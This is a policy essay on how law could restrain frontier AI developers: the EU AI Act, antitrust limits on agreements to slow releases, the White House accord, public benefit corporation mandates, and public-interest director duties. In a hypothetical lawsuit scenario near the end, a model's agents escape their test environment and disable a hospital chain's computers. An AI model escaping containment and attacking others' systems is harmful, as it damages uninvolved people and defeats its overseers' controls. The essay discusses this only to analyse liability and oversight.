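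For the first year, the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, examine a model, order changes and, if necessary, have the model withdrawn. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The Act shows that a legislature can impose common safety duties on frontier developers from several countries at once, because it applies to anyone who sells in the EU. It is weaker evidence that such duties make developers hold back when doing so would put them at a disadvantage. Each developer is the first to judge whether its own precautions are adequate, and the Act does not limit the pace of development. If a board wanted to wait six months longer than the Act requires, its rivals would still be free to launch.

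### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down

Two AI developers that both want to wait six months could commit a crime in the United States by agreeing to do so. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts usually rule an agreement that does nothing but limit output illegal without considering whether it did any good. Executives can go to prison, and customers who paid more because of the agreement can sue for three times their losses. EU competition law contains a similar ban.

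Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had barred its members from competing on price before a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that cheap bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because a group of competitors may not decide for itself that competition is bad for the public. An agreement between AI developers to delay their models for safety would rest on much the same argument as the society's.

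Antitrust regulators have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting to a conspiracy. Companies that are allowed to agree on the pace of progress may delay safety improvements as well as dangerous products, or may use the reduced competition to raise prices.

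Some coordination remains legal. A company can delay its own model, and a rival that sees this can independently decide to do the same. The repeated game that Fudenberg and Koh modelled works this way, with companies watching and responding to each other without a contract. In practice, it is hard to stay clearly within the law, because a prosecutor would look for the same talks that would help rivals trust each other. Competitors may lobby together for a law. They can usually also agree on how to test a model, because courts weigh the benefits of shared technical standards against any harm to competition, but agreeing on when to release it is much riskier.

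Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could exempt it from antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a partial precedent, since it lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call reported that the June draft would have extended that law through fiscal 2035. But the law covers only information sharing, while a pact on pacing would restrict what companies make and when.

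The Defense Production Act is a closer precedent. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An exemption for AI would need comparable safeguards: officials at the meetings, published terms, no discussion of prices and an expiry date.

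The simplest solution is for the government to set the limit itself. If CAISI caps the growth of capabilities, the companies are obeying an order and don't need an agreement with one another. This gives supporters of a mandate a second argument, separate from the danger of cheating, because even developers that trusted one another completely might need the state's help to hold back together lawfully.

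### The White House Accord as a trial of self-regulation

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. Newsday (2026) reported that in June 2026 the president signed an order letting federal officials examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer chose to take part. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed in September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it, but Microsoft did not.

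*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they hack into systems without permission. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive both sets of findings and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the accord morally binding. Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu.

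The commitments had no dates at first, but the White House published some on December 3, after a meeting between the companies and the government's AI task force. The companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold the first board review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

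If all six companies meet the December deadline, that will be evidence that they can coordinate on inexpensive measures under pressure from the White House. It will be only weak evidence that they would hold back, because hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer almost nothing compared with a six-month delay. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go. The harder test will come when an auditor finds a serious fault in a model just as a rival is about to launch. The board can then wait or go ahead, and the company won't be fined for going ahead. Missing the deadline would be more informative, since it would suggest that companies break voluntary promises even when keeping them costs little.

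### Rules that are too weak or out of date

A common rule removes the competitive penalty only for the precautions it requires. Suppose the law requires one month of testing and a company's board wants six. The company can take the first month without falling behind its competitors, but the other five still put it at a disadvantage. If the rule requires little enough, nearly all of the original problem remains, and politicians may feel that they have dealt with it. Hashim made a similar complaint about Anthropic's October draft, which he thought could forestall stronger regulation later.

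This objection is serious for some mandates but weak against mandates in general. A weak minimum standard leaves a cautious company no worse off than having no law, provided it doesn't also override stricter state rules or shield companies from lawsuits. Those provisions could make a weak rule harmful, and Amodei's November essay opposes both, though it allows that federal law might override the states in a few areas. Lawmakers can also tighten a weak standard later, which is easier when an agency, inspectors and test results already exist than when they have to be created after an accident.

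The other worry is that the technology will change while the rule stays the same. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and after ChatGPT appeared the EU "scrambled to modify" it to cover generative AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In his June essay, Amodei described the more general Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

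The usual answer is to put the goals in the statute and let an agency revise the details. Under the EU's Act, the Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law. The SAFE draft leaves standards and growth bounds to CAISI, and Jacobs says the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". But an agency that can tighten a rule quickly can also loosen it quickly, or apply it more strictly to companies the president dislikes. Amodei asked for protections against political favouritism for this reason, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes the concern easy to understand.

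Delay may be the more immediate problem. FRONTIER went from a discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, rightly calls this fast for Congress. Passing a bill takes longer, and most of SAFE's measures would apply only 18 months after that. If Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Amodei's September warning about a swarm that could take over the internet covered the period to September 2027. Only the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would be available by then, and the office using that power would not yet have embedded evaluators to tell it when to act.

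## The case for requiring public benefit corporations

Until a mandate such as the SAFE AI Act takes effect, each developer's board decides whether to hold a model back. Corporate-purpose reform would influence that decision directly by changing the goals directors must pursue. The simplest version would require every frontier developer to be a public benefit corporation (PBC), as OpenAI and Anthropic already are.

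### A legal reason to wait

Suppose a company's directors believe that releasing a model next week would be profitable but would endanger people outside the company. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, argue that the norm of maximizing shareholder wealth then favours profit, at least in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. The business judgment rule still lets an ordinary board wait if it gives a financial reason. The directors of a public benefit corporation can record their real reason in the minutes, for example that waiting will cost shareholders $2 billion but is worth it because the model might hurt people.

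Such a duty could also cover decisions that a regulator never sees. Directors can get test results before anyone outside the company does, and they can ask about training runs and internal uses that no statute mentions. McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect conventional regulation of AI to struggle because officials know less than the companies, and because governments that want powerful AI for their armies may not want to restrain it.

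Any company can already choose to become a public benefit corporation, but a voluntary mission mostly binds companies whose founders cared about the public anyway. Those companies must compete for money and engineers with rivals that promise higher returns. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe an extreme remedy, in which only companies with an approved structure could develop AI. A federal regulator would charter them and could revoke the charter of one that behaved unsafely. No developer in the country could then gain an advantage by having a purely commercial purpose, although a company could still move abroad. In Gan's model, risk fell sharply when labs counted the damage to one another, but this result depended on every lab doing so. A mandate is the only version of the reform designed to cover them all.

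### What Delaware requires of a PBC

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so it makes sense to start with Delaware law. Four provisions of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter are relevant here.

Under section 362, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. Almost any positive effect on people other than the shareholders qualifies, whether artistic, medical or technological. A developer could promise to reduce the risk of AI catastrophes, but it could also promise to advance science, which might be a reason to release a model sooner.

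Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's named benefit. The people affected include victims of a cyberattack, even if the named benefit is education. But the section doesn't specify how much weight to give each interest. In the running example, when rivals wait too, a delay costs the company $2 billion and prevents $5 billion of harm. A board that values preventing a dollar of harm to outsiders at more than 40 cents will wait, while one that uses a lower value will release the model, and either decision meets the balancing requirement.

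A court will accept either decision if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless it was one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest, so a director with a billion dollars in stock can vote for the release and still count as disinterested. A lawsuit is most likely to succeed against directors who never read the test results.

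Even then, the directors may not have to pay damages. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Section 365 treats a failure to balance interests as excusable unless there was a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. The main threat is therefore a court order about the decision itself.

Section 366 requires the company to give shareholders a statement at least every two years. It must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about progress under those standards, and an assessment of the results. The board chooses the standards and does not have to publish the statement. A statement on this schedule could arrive after the company has replaced most of the models it covers.

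Section 367 limits who can enforce the balancing duty. Only shareholders can sue, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares on the day they file. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a listed developer worth $1.5 trillion, the first figure is

0.02 × $1,500 billion = $30 billion

Very few investors could hold that much, but they need only $2 million in shares, or about one share in every 750,000. A thousand people with $2,000 each could bring the case together. The $2 million threshold applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

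An unlisted company has no such alternative. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) puts OpenAI's value in June 2026 at $840 billion, so its shareholders would have needed $16.8 billion of stock to sue. Anthropic's listing in November therefore made its balancing duty far easier to enforce, though the duty itself did not change. Other rules still apply. For example, people who buy shares after a decision generally cannot sue over it on the company's behalf.

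Under Section 365, directors also owe no duty to the people the company affects or is supposed to benefit. Directors must weigh the interests of people outside the company, but those people cannot enforce that requirement.

### What a mandate would have to settle

A law that only required developers to become PBCs would leave most of the important choices to the developers. Delaware already allows much stricter terms, but each company decides whether to put them in its charter.

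| Question | Delaware's default | What a mandate could require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the benefit? | Whatever the company names | A safety aim that the law sets for all developers |
| How much does it count? | Directors balance it against other interests | It comes before profit when a risk is severe |
| Who reads the reports? | Shareholders, every two years | The public, every year, after an outside audit |
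| Can the company leave the form? | Yes, if a majority of shares approves | Not while it is a frontier developer |
| Is failing to balance disloyal? | Not without a conflict of interest | Yes |
| Who can sue? | Shareholders above the threshold | Shareholders and a public official |

The law would also have to specify which company converts. Otherwise, Alphabet could put Google's AI work into a new subsidiary and make only that subsidiary a PBC. As the sole shareholder, Alphabet would choose every director, and nobody else could sue under section 367. Converting Alphabet itself would avoid this, but the new duty would then also cover its advertising and video businesses. SpaceX raises the same problem. Delaware also cannot convert SpaceX, because it is a Texas corporation, so a mandate would probably have to come from Congress.

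The right to give up benefit corporation status matters because a developer has already used it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024 by amending its charter. It did not announce the change publicly, and a year later it still described itself in court as a benefit corporation. Delaware required a two-thirds vote to leave until 2020, when it lowered the threshold to a simple majority.

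PBCs can require a supermajority vote to drop their PBC status or change their stated benefit, but most don't. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, examined the charters of all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding blank-cheque companies, and found this requirement in only four. Of the other 15, 13 required a supermajority to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause but had not used one to protect the mission.

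### The nearest bills

No bill in Congress appears to require frontier developers to become PBCs. The closest model is an older bill that covers large companies of every kind. *Warren Introduces Accountable Capitalism Act* (2018), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, announced a bill to make American companies answer to more than their shareholders. In a summary, her office traced the bill's approach to the benefit corporation. Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, reintroduced it in December 2024, weeks before that Congress ended.

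The U.S. Senate's *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2024) would require any American company with more than $1 billion in annual receipts to obtain a federal charter from a new office in the Commerce Department. The company would have to adopt the purpose of creating a "general public benefit", meaning a material positive impact on society from its business as a whole. Its directors would have to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects.

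This is much firmer than Delaware's law in one respect. A Delaware PBC can give up its status by shareholder vote, but a company under this proposal could give up the charter only after its receipts fell below the threshold. Employees would also elect at least two-fifths of the directors. Directors and officers could not sell newly acquired shares for five years, which would give them a personal reason to worry about a disaster three years away.

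The duty itself would be no stronger under the bill. Directors would not have to prioritize any interest, and they would not owe damages for failing to create a public benefit. Because the law would judge the company's impact as a whole, a developer could weigh the usefulness of all its other models against the danger of one. Suing would be harder than in Delaware because shareholders would need 2% of a class of shares, with no $2 million alternative. In a $1.5 trillion company with one class, they would need $30 billion in shares.

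The bill also fits the AI industry imperfectly. It would cover today's largest developers but miss a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything. The employees who elected directors might not vote for caution, since many AI researchers own stock in their employers.

Recent AI proposals take other approaches. The Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) describes a plan to require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States. The plan centers on federal oversight, safety mandates and structural separation. It would also put union and public-interest representatives on boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Those board seats would change who makes the decision,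 which may matter more than changing what directors must consider.

PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the stock of the biggest AI companies for a public fund. If those companies were also PBCs, the fund could easily meet the shareholding threshold for enforcing their duties.

A proposed California ballot measure could discourage AI companies from becoming public benefit corporations (PBCs). The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits Engaged in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a commission that would oversee AI companies incorporated as PBCs or nonprofits under California law. These companies would have to demonstrate their public benefit and get approval before substantially expanding their systems' capabilities.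 Needing approval is a serious restraint, but a developer could avoid it by having no public purpose, because the requirements would not apply to ordinary corporations. On that description, they would not apply to Delaware PBCs either.

State legislatures have shown little interest in tightening the rules for public benefit corporations. The Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026) found only three state bills on social-enterprise forms in 2025, none of which concerned AI.

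### Whether PBCs behave differently

Dammann's study is the most direct test among listed companies. It matched each of the 19 PBCs with 20 ordinary corporations, also from Delaware, of similar size and time on the market. The two groups' scores for environmental, social and governance performance did not differ significantly. With only 19 PBCs, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and such scores don't measure whether a company would delay a dangerous product. Still, the result counts against expecting the form to transform a company. Dammann thinks it is too early to tighten the law and would rather wait to see which charter provisions work.

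Researchers have also studied whether the form hurts a business. Chen and Mezzanotti identified more than 6,000 PBCs registered in Delaware by the end of 2024. Among start-ups founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other start-ups. The gap narrowed to about 3 percentage points after they controlled for founding year, industry and location and excluded companies that had converted later. Investments in PBCs also led to successful exits, such as stock-market listings, at least as often as investments in ordinary start-ups.

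In *Social Mission and Startup Survival*, Staples and Sharma (2026) followed companies formed in California in 2012 and 2013. By 2025, 18 of 99 benefit corporations (18%) were still active, compared with 34 of 138 conventional ones (25%). The difference was not statistically significant.

These findings weaken the objection that a public purpose deters investors, but they come from companies that chose the form. Chen and Mezzanotti attribute much of the funding advantage to investors who want social impact as well as profit. Venture firms became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after they raised a fund with such aims. A mandate would also impose the form on companies and investors without those aims. Founders also have mixed motives for adopting it. Rocca (2025), in *Benefit Corporations*, surveyed 118 Italian companies that had converted and found that managers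 mainly wanted to strengthen trust among employees, customers and others they dealt with.

The closest thing to a test without self-selection is Nevada's decision to give managers more freedom to pursue goals other than shareholder wealth. Chen and Mezzanotti cite research by Bennett, Stulz and Wang that found weaker governance and lower investment at the affected public companies. That should worry supporters of a mandate, though Nevada gave managers discretion without a public duty, and lower investment is not obviously bad if the money would have gone into a dangerous race.

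xAI looks like a useful case because it dropped the form and kept its founder. Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, presents the company as proof that PBCs don't work, pointing to its polluting supercomputer in Memphis and a chatbot that praised Hitler. But xAI had given up its benefit status in May 2024, before it announced the supercomputer and more than a year before the chatbot incident. These episodes therefore cannot show that the form failed. Nor do they show that the form had been working, because xAI was barely a year old when it left and had done little to compare them with.

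### Balancing, ranking and specific promises

The main objection to a mandate is that a duty to balance permits almost any decision. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021), an early study of the form, noted that critics have called PBCs a way to "green wash" ordinary profit-seeking. McDonnell and Rozenshtein largely agree. They think a company can use the public as a pretext, and that purpose statements, fiduciary duties and disclosure will do little to prevent this.

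In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, Anthropic refused the military's terms, and OpenAI, also a PBC, then signed a contract that it said had stronger safeguards. OpenAI said that a good future requires close collaboration between AI companies and the government, and the Grunin Center thought this fitted the company's charter. The center concluded that PBC status had not constrained the companies. That seems right about OpenAI. Anthropic's status may still have made it legally safer to refuse, which is the kind of permission supporters want the form to give, but nobody outside the boardroom can tell whether it affected the decision.

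One reply is to rank the interests. According to Frazier, the operating agreement of OpenAI LP, OpenAI's earlier for-profit company, did this by providing that the duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Under such a clause, directors who thought a release would set back the mission could not justify it by the profit it would bring. The arrangement did not deter all investors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein wrote that OpenAI sought $6.5 billion in its 2024 funding round and attracted more than it wanted, though reports were already circulating that it planned to change its structure.

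But ranking helps only when the directors see a conflict. If a board believes that humanity is safer when a careful company stays in the lead, it may conclude that releasing the model serves the mission. It would then release the model under either a ranked or a balancing clause.

A specific promise is harder to reinterpret. Marquis would require PBCs to adopt measurable goals with deadlines, tie bonuses to them, and publish independently audited reports each year. Each company would also have an ethics officer who could halt a product. A frontier developer's charter might forbid releasing any model that failed a named test for biological-weapons risk. A judge would then only have to decide whether the model had failed, without weighing profit against lives.

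Keeping such a promise up to date is difficult. A test written in 2027 may be useless by 2029, but if the company can easily amend its charter, it can also easily weaken it. The charter could instead refer to tests that a government office revises, but the company would then be obeying a safety regulation written into its charter. Lawmakers could apply the same tests to every developer without converting any of them into public benefit corporations. Conversion would add a duty to consider dangers that no test covers yet, but those are the cases in which a court would find it hardest to tell a bad decision from a reasonable one.

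## The case for duties owed to the public and wider rights to sue

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty in a public benefit corporation, and they will often have profited from a dangerous release. Schwarcz (2016), in *Misalignment*, described the same problem at banks, whose shareholders have no interest in suing managers for shifting losses onto the public.

Reformers who want more than a benefit clause propose three main changes. A duty owed to the public would make endangering outsiders without good reason a breach, whereas a benefit clause makes their safety one consideration among several. Wider standing would let victims, citizens or officials sue over a breach. Public representatives on the board would take part in decisions before anyone was hurt.

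Letting members of the public sue would achieve little without a stricter duty, because under Delaware's balancing rule they would still lose to a board that had read the test results and released the model anyway. Someone who cares about the stricter duty must also be able to sue, or the duty will achieve little.

### What reformers proposed for banks after 2008

The most detailed proposals came out of the 2008 financial crisis, when banks' losses spread to people who had never dealt with them. In 2014, Armour and Gordon argued in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* that the usual justification for maximizing share price fails for the largest banks. That justification holds that a board can safely pursue the highest share price because lawsuits and regulation make the company pay for the harm it does.

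Lawsuits over bank failures fail partly because courts seldom compensate purely financial losses. After an oil spill, a beachfront hotel with oil in its swimming pool can recover lost profits, but a hotel a few streets inland usually can't, even if its guests also stay away. Nearly everyone hurt by a bank failure is like the inland hotel, with losses that are only financial. By the time they could sue, the bank is also bankrupt, unless the government has rescued it.

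Regulation falls short because rules have gaps and regulators know less than the firms they oversee. A company run only to raise its share price may find it cheaper to exploit the gaps, or to lobby for more of them, than to reduce the danger. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, banks met limits on risky assets by buying the riskiest assets within each permitted class.

Armour and Gordon's most original argument is that many of a bank's shareholders would want it to be more careful. They imagine a bank worth $1 million. Its manager owns half, and outside investors own the other half along with $100 million of shares in other companies. A gamble has a 90% chance of earning the bank $333,000 and a 10% chance of destroying it, so on average the manager and the investors each gain about $100,000. But if the bank's failure would also cut the value of the rest of the market by 10%, the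 investors lose an average of $1 million on their other shares. That leaves them about $900,000 worse off, even though the gamble raises the bank's share price.

Schwarcz made a different complaint, that regulation lags behind innovation. Regulators have to understand a new product before they can write rules for it, while the managers selling it already have, or should have, the latest information. *Regulating Corporate Governance in the Public Interest* (2016) sets out the accepted case against a public duty, which is that profit-seeking creates jobs and other benefits that outweigh the harm, and that specific rules can deal with much of that harm. The claim about specific rules is weak if those rules always arrive late.

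| | Armour and Gordon | Schwarcz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | Review and oversee the bank's risks | Avoid excessive risks that could sink the firm and harm the public |
| Owed to | The company | The public, in addition to investors |
| Standard for directors | Negligence | At least "slight care", or a set calculation done in good faith |
| Who sues | Shareholders, for the company, after a large loss | A government agency, or a citizen in its name |
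| What a director pays | An amount based on earnings from the job | Up to $250,000 per risk, at least a tenth of it uninsured |

In Schwarcz's version, directors compare investors' expected gain with the public's expected loss. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of earning investors $50 million and a 20% chance of losing them $20 million. Its expected value to them is 40 − 4 = $36 million. If the project fails, the whole firm has a 10% chance of collapsing, which would cost the public $500 million. The expected public cost is 0.2 × 0.1 × 500 = $10 million, so the directors may go ahead. If a collapse would cost $1.5 billion, the expected public cost rises to $30 million. The gain is still larger, but Schwarcz wants a margin of safety, so the project might count as excessive.

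Negligence liability for bank directors is an old idea. In 1880 New York's highest court observed that neglect that was slight at a turnpike company might be gross at a savings bank. American law moved away from that standard after the government began insuring deposits in the 1930s. The modern proposals remain largely untested, and Armour and Gordon said they were far more certain of the problem than of their solution.

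### Applying these duties to a risky model

In the running example, an early release earns the company $2 billion but has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $5 billion, so Schwarcz's calculation rules the release out. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected damage is only $500 million and the board may go ahead.

The result depends on a probability that the directors estimate themselves. Schwarcz would have the government estimate the damage from a bank's collapse, because managers are poorly placed to do so, but leave the probabilities to them. With a new AI model, the probability is the hardest number to estimate and the easiest to understate. A board that wanted to launch could estimate it at 0.1%, and a court looking only for slight care would seldom object. An AI version of the duty would therefore need someone outside the company, such as an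 independent evaluator, to estimate the probability or at least check it.

The duty would also need a new trigger for AI developers. Schwarcz applies it only to risks that could make the firm fail, since a bank harms the public mainly by collapsing, but an AI developer could do enormous damage and remain in business.

Armour and Gordon doubted that their argument extended far beyond finance. Accidents at nuclear plants and oil wells do direct physical harm, and the victims can sue. BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill had cost the company $42.7 billion by the end of 2013. But Armour and Gordon noted that faulty software might cause purely economic losses. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, the harm would be physical, as in an oil spill, but the damage could easily exceed what the developer was worth. A swarm of AI agents that took down the internet would be closer to a bank failure,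 because most of the losses would fall on businesses that had suffered no physical damage.

Their point about diversified shareholders may be more useful for AI than the duty they based on it. Suppose a pension fund owns 5% of every listed company. The early release earns it 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million. If half of the expected damage falls on other listed companies, the fund loses 5% of $2.5 billion, or $125 million, so it should want the board to wait. It also has less reason to worry about losing business to competitors, because a customer who leaves one listed developer for another moves money between two companies the fund partly owns. A board that served such investors would count more of the external harm and less of the business lost to rivals.

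In practice, diversified investors rarely press a board to be careful. Clients judge fund managers against other fund managers, who often hold the same shares and would benefit equally from the pressure. Founders with most of their wealth in one company have the opposite interest from diversified investors, and some control the vote.

### Britain, India and France

Several countries already require directors to consider people other than shareholders. Schwarcz mentions an Icelandic law under which some financial firms must operate in the interests of the entire economy. The laws of Britain, India and France cover companies in general, but outsiders have had trouble using any of them against directors.

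Section 172 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so, they must consider matters such as the long term, employees, the community and the environment. In its notes on the Act, the government calls this "enlightened shareholder value" and leaves business decisions to the directors' good faith. Apart from the company itself, shareholders are the main group who can bring a claim, and they need a court's permission to continue it.

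ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 shares in the oil company Shell, sought that permission in 2023. It asked the High Court to declare that Shell's directors had breached their duties and order them to adopt a proper strategy on climate risk. It argued that the directors' general duties implied more specific ones, including a duty to give climate risk "appropriate weight". In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, the judge, Trower (2023), refused permission, agreeing with Shell that such duties were too vague to enforce and that directors decide how much each factor counts. According to DAC Beachcroft's *ClientEarth v Shell*, he concluded that someone acting properly for the company would not have continued the claim. A shareholder who asked a British court to make an AI developer give "appropriate weight" to biological weapons would probably fail for the same reasons.

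India's law is broader. Section 166(2) of its Companies Act 2013 requires directors to act in the best interests of the company, its employees, the shareholders and the community, and "for the protection of environment", as quoted in Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *Corporate Social Responsibility Must Include Environmental Responsibility*. The community's interests therefore matter even when serving them doesn't benefit shareholders. According to TaxTMI, India's Supreme Court said in December 2025 that this broader fiduciary duty had replaced the narrow focus on shareholder value.

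That ruling helps claimants less than its language suggests. It concerned the Great Indian Bustard, a critically endangered bird. According to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court extends environmental duties to corporate sector*, the case began in 2019 as a constitutional petition to protect wildlife, so it did not test whether a member of the public can sue a director. The Companies Act allows class actions by shareholders and depositors but not by the community. A director who breaches section 166 can be fined at most 500,000 rupees, or less than $6,000.

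France's 2019 PACTE law requires every company to consider the social and environmental issues raised by its business, but failing to do so does not invalidate a company's decision. A company can also choose to become a *société à mission*, with social goals in its articles and an independent body to check its progress. If it neglects those goals, a prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to take away the title, which is all the company stands to lose.

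An earlier French law, from 2017, gives outsiders more power. It requires very large companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm to people and the environment, and anyone with a legitimate interest can ask a court to enforce this duty. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal service, La Poste, to improve its plan after a trade union sued. The court only had to compare the plan with the statute's requirements, so it could do this without running the postal service. A similar law for AI could let outsiders challenge a developer that had no serious plan for containing its agents.

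### A lawsuit over an ignored warning

Suppose engineers at a listed Delaware developer write a memo warning that a new model's agents sometimes break out of their test environment and attack other companies' systems. The memo is in the board's papers, but the directors approve the release without discussing the warning. Two months later the agents disable a hospital chain's computers. The chain loses $300 million, and the developer loses several large customers.

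The hospital chain can now sue only the company, while a shareholder can sue the directors on the company's behalf. Armour and Gordon would keep that arrangement. Under Schwarcz's draft law, a government agency or any citizen acting in its name, including the engineer who wrote the memo, could sue the directors. Federal courts normally hear only claimants who have suffered an injury themselves. But the Supreme Court has let citizens sue over fraud against the government, on the theory that the law assigns them part of the government's claim, and Schwarcz relies on the same theory.

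The hospital chain has to prove that the model attacked its computers and that the developer's carelessness was responsible. The memo helps to prove carelessness, but proving that the model made the attack may require the developer's own logs. A shareholder has to connect the board's neglect to the company's losses, and the directors may reply that they would have released the model even if they had discussed the memo. The notes to Britain's Companies Act accept that defence when the directors acted in good faith. Schwarcz's draft avoids the problem of proving causation because the breach is taking the risk without assessing it first. The agency wouldn't need to prove that the breach caused the attack, and could even sue before an attack happened.

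Most large Delaware companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, so today the shareholder would have to prove disloyalty or bad faith. Overlooking one memo might not meet that standard, but making no real effort to monitor a central danger can. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors on that ground, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Armour and Gordon would require only negligence, and the undiscussed memo would be strong evidence of it. Under Schwarcz's test, directors who ignored the memo would probably lose, but they might win if they had discussed it for ten minutes.

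The remedies differ in who receives the money and how much. The hospital chain can collect its $300 million from the company if the company can pay. In the Boeing case, the directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement to Boeing, not to the victims' families. Armour and Gordon would also send the money to the company, but they would restrict insurance so that directors felt the loss. Under Schwarcz's draft, a board of nine would owe at most $2.25 million (9 × $250,000). If the agency took over a citizen's case, the citizen would receive 15% to 30% of the amount recovered, or at most $675,000.

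These sums are tiny compared with the $2 billion the company gains by launching early. They might worry an outside director who lives on a salary, but would hardly worry a founder with billions in stock. The agency's power to stop the release would matter far more, but only if the agency learned of the memo in time. Schwarcz therefore proposes to protect employees who report breaches and to require directors to report them.

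### Hindsight, rivals and technical judgment

After a disaster, the memo that predicted it looks decisive, though before the release it may have been one of two hundred warnings, most of them about things that never happened. Armour and Gordon accept that judges will rule with hindsight, and even count this as an advantage, because standards across an industry may be too low. This is hard on a board that was careful but unlucky. Schwarcz would judge directors by what they should have known at the time and protect those who followed a reasonable procedure. This is fairer, but it encourages boards to produce paperwork. Either approach might also lead managers to discourage engineers from writing down their worries, which would make the company less safe.

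Rivals could also misuse the right to sue. A competitor might gain billions by delaying a launch by three months, and could spend little to find a citizen willing to bring the case. Elon Musk already owned a competing developer when he sued OpenAI over its mission in 2024. British courts must consider whether a shareholder is acting in good faith, and Taylor Wessing (2023) noted that the Shell litigation produced guidance on a claimant's motives. Schwarcz's draft would keep a citizen's complaint secret for up to 60 days while the agency decided whether to take over the case, and a citizen who lost a frivolous case might have to pay the directors' legal costs. But if the agency declined, the citizen could continue alone. An AI law could let the agency dismiss such cases, as the government can in fraud suits, and could allow only the agency to seek an order stopping a release. Banning all suits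 by competitors would go too far, because competitors are among the few outsiders who can recognise a dangerous shortcut.

The most serious difficulty is that judges lack technical knowledge. Armour and Gordon admit that judges understand financial risk less well than regulators do, but argue that courts are harder to lobby. They also cite the poor record of official enforcement. After the crisis, British regulators brought proceedings against only one senior executive of a large bank, who paid a fine of about $750,000 after earning roughly $3.7 million in one year. That record is a good reason to let someone besides the regulator sue, but it does not help a judge decide whether a model has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

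Courts can competently decide whether directors received a memo about a model's dangers, discussed it and asked the engineers about it. A duty enforced this way should make boards pay attention to warnings. It would do much less to restrain directors who studied the memo, honestly judged the danger small and released the model because a rival was about to launch.

Public directors could question that judgment before the release. Schwarcz suggests a milder version, in which one manager advocates for the public and the others may consider that manager's views. In the example, a public director could insist that the board discuss the memo and hear from its authors. But with one vote in nine, the director could not stop the release unless the law also gave public directors a veto or a right to alert the regulator.

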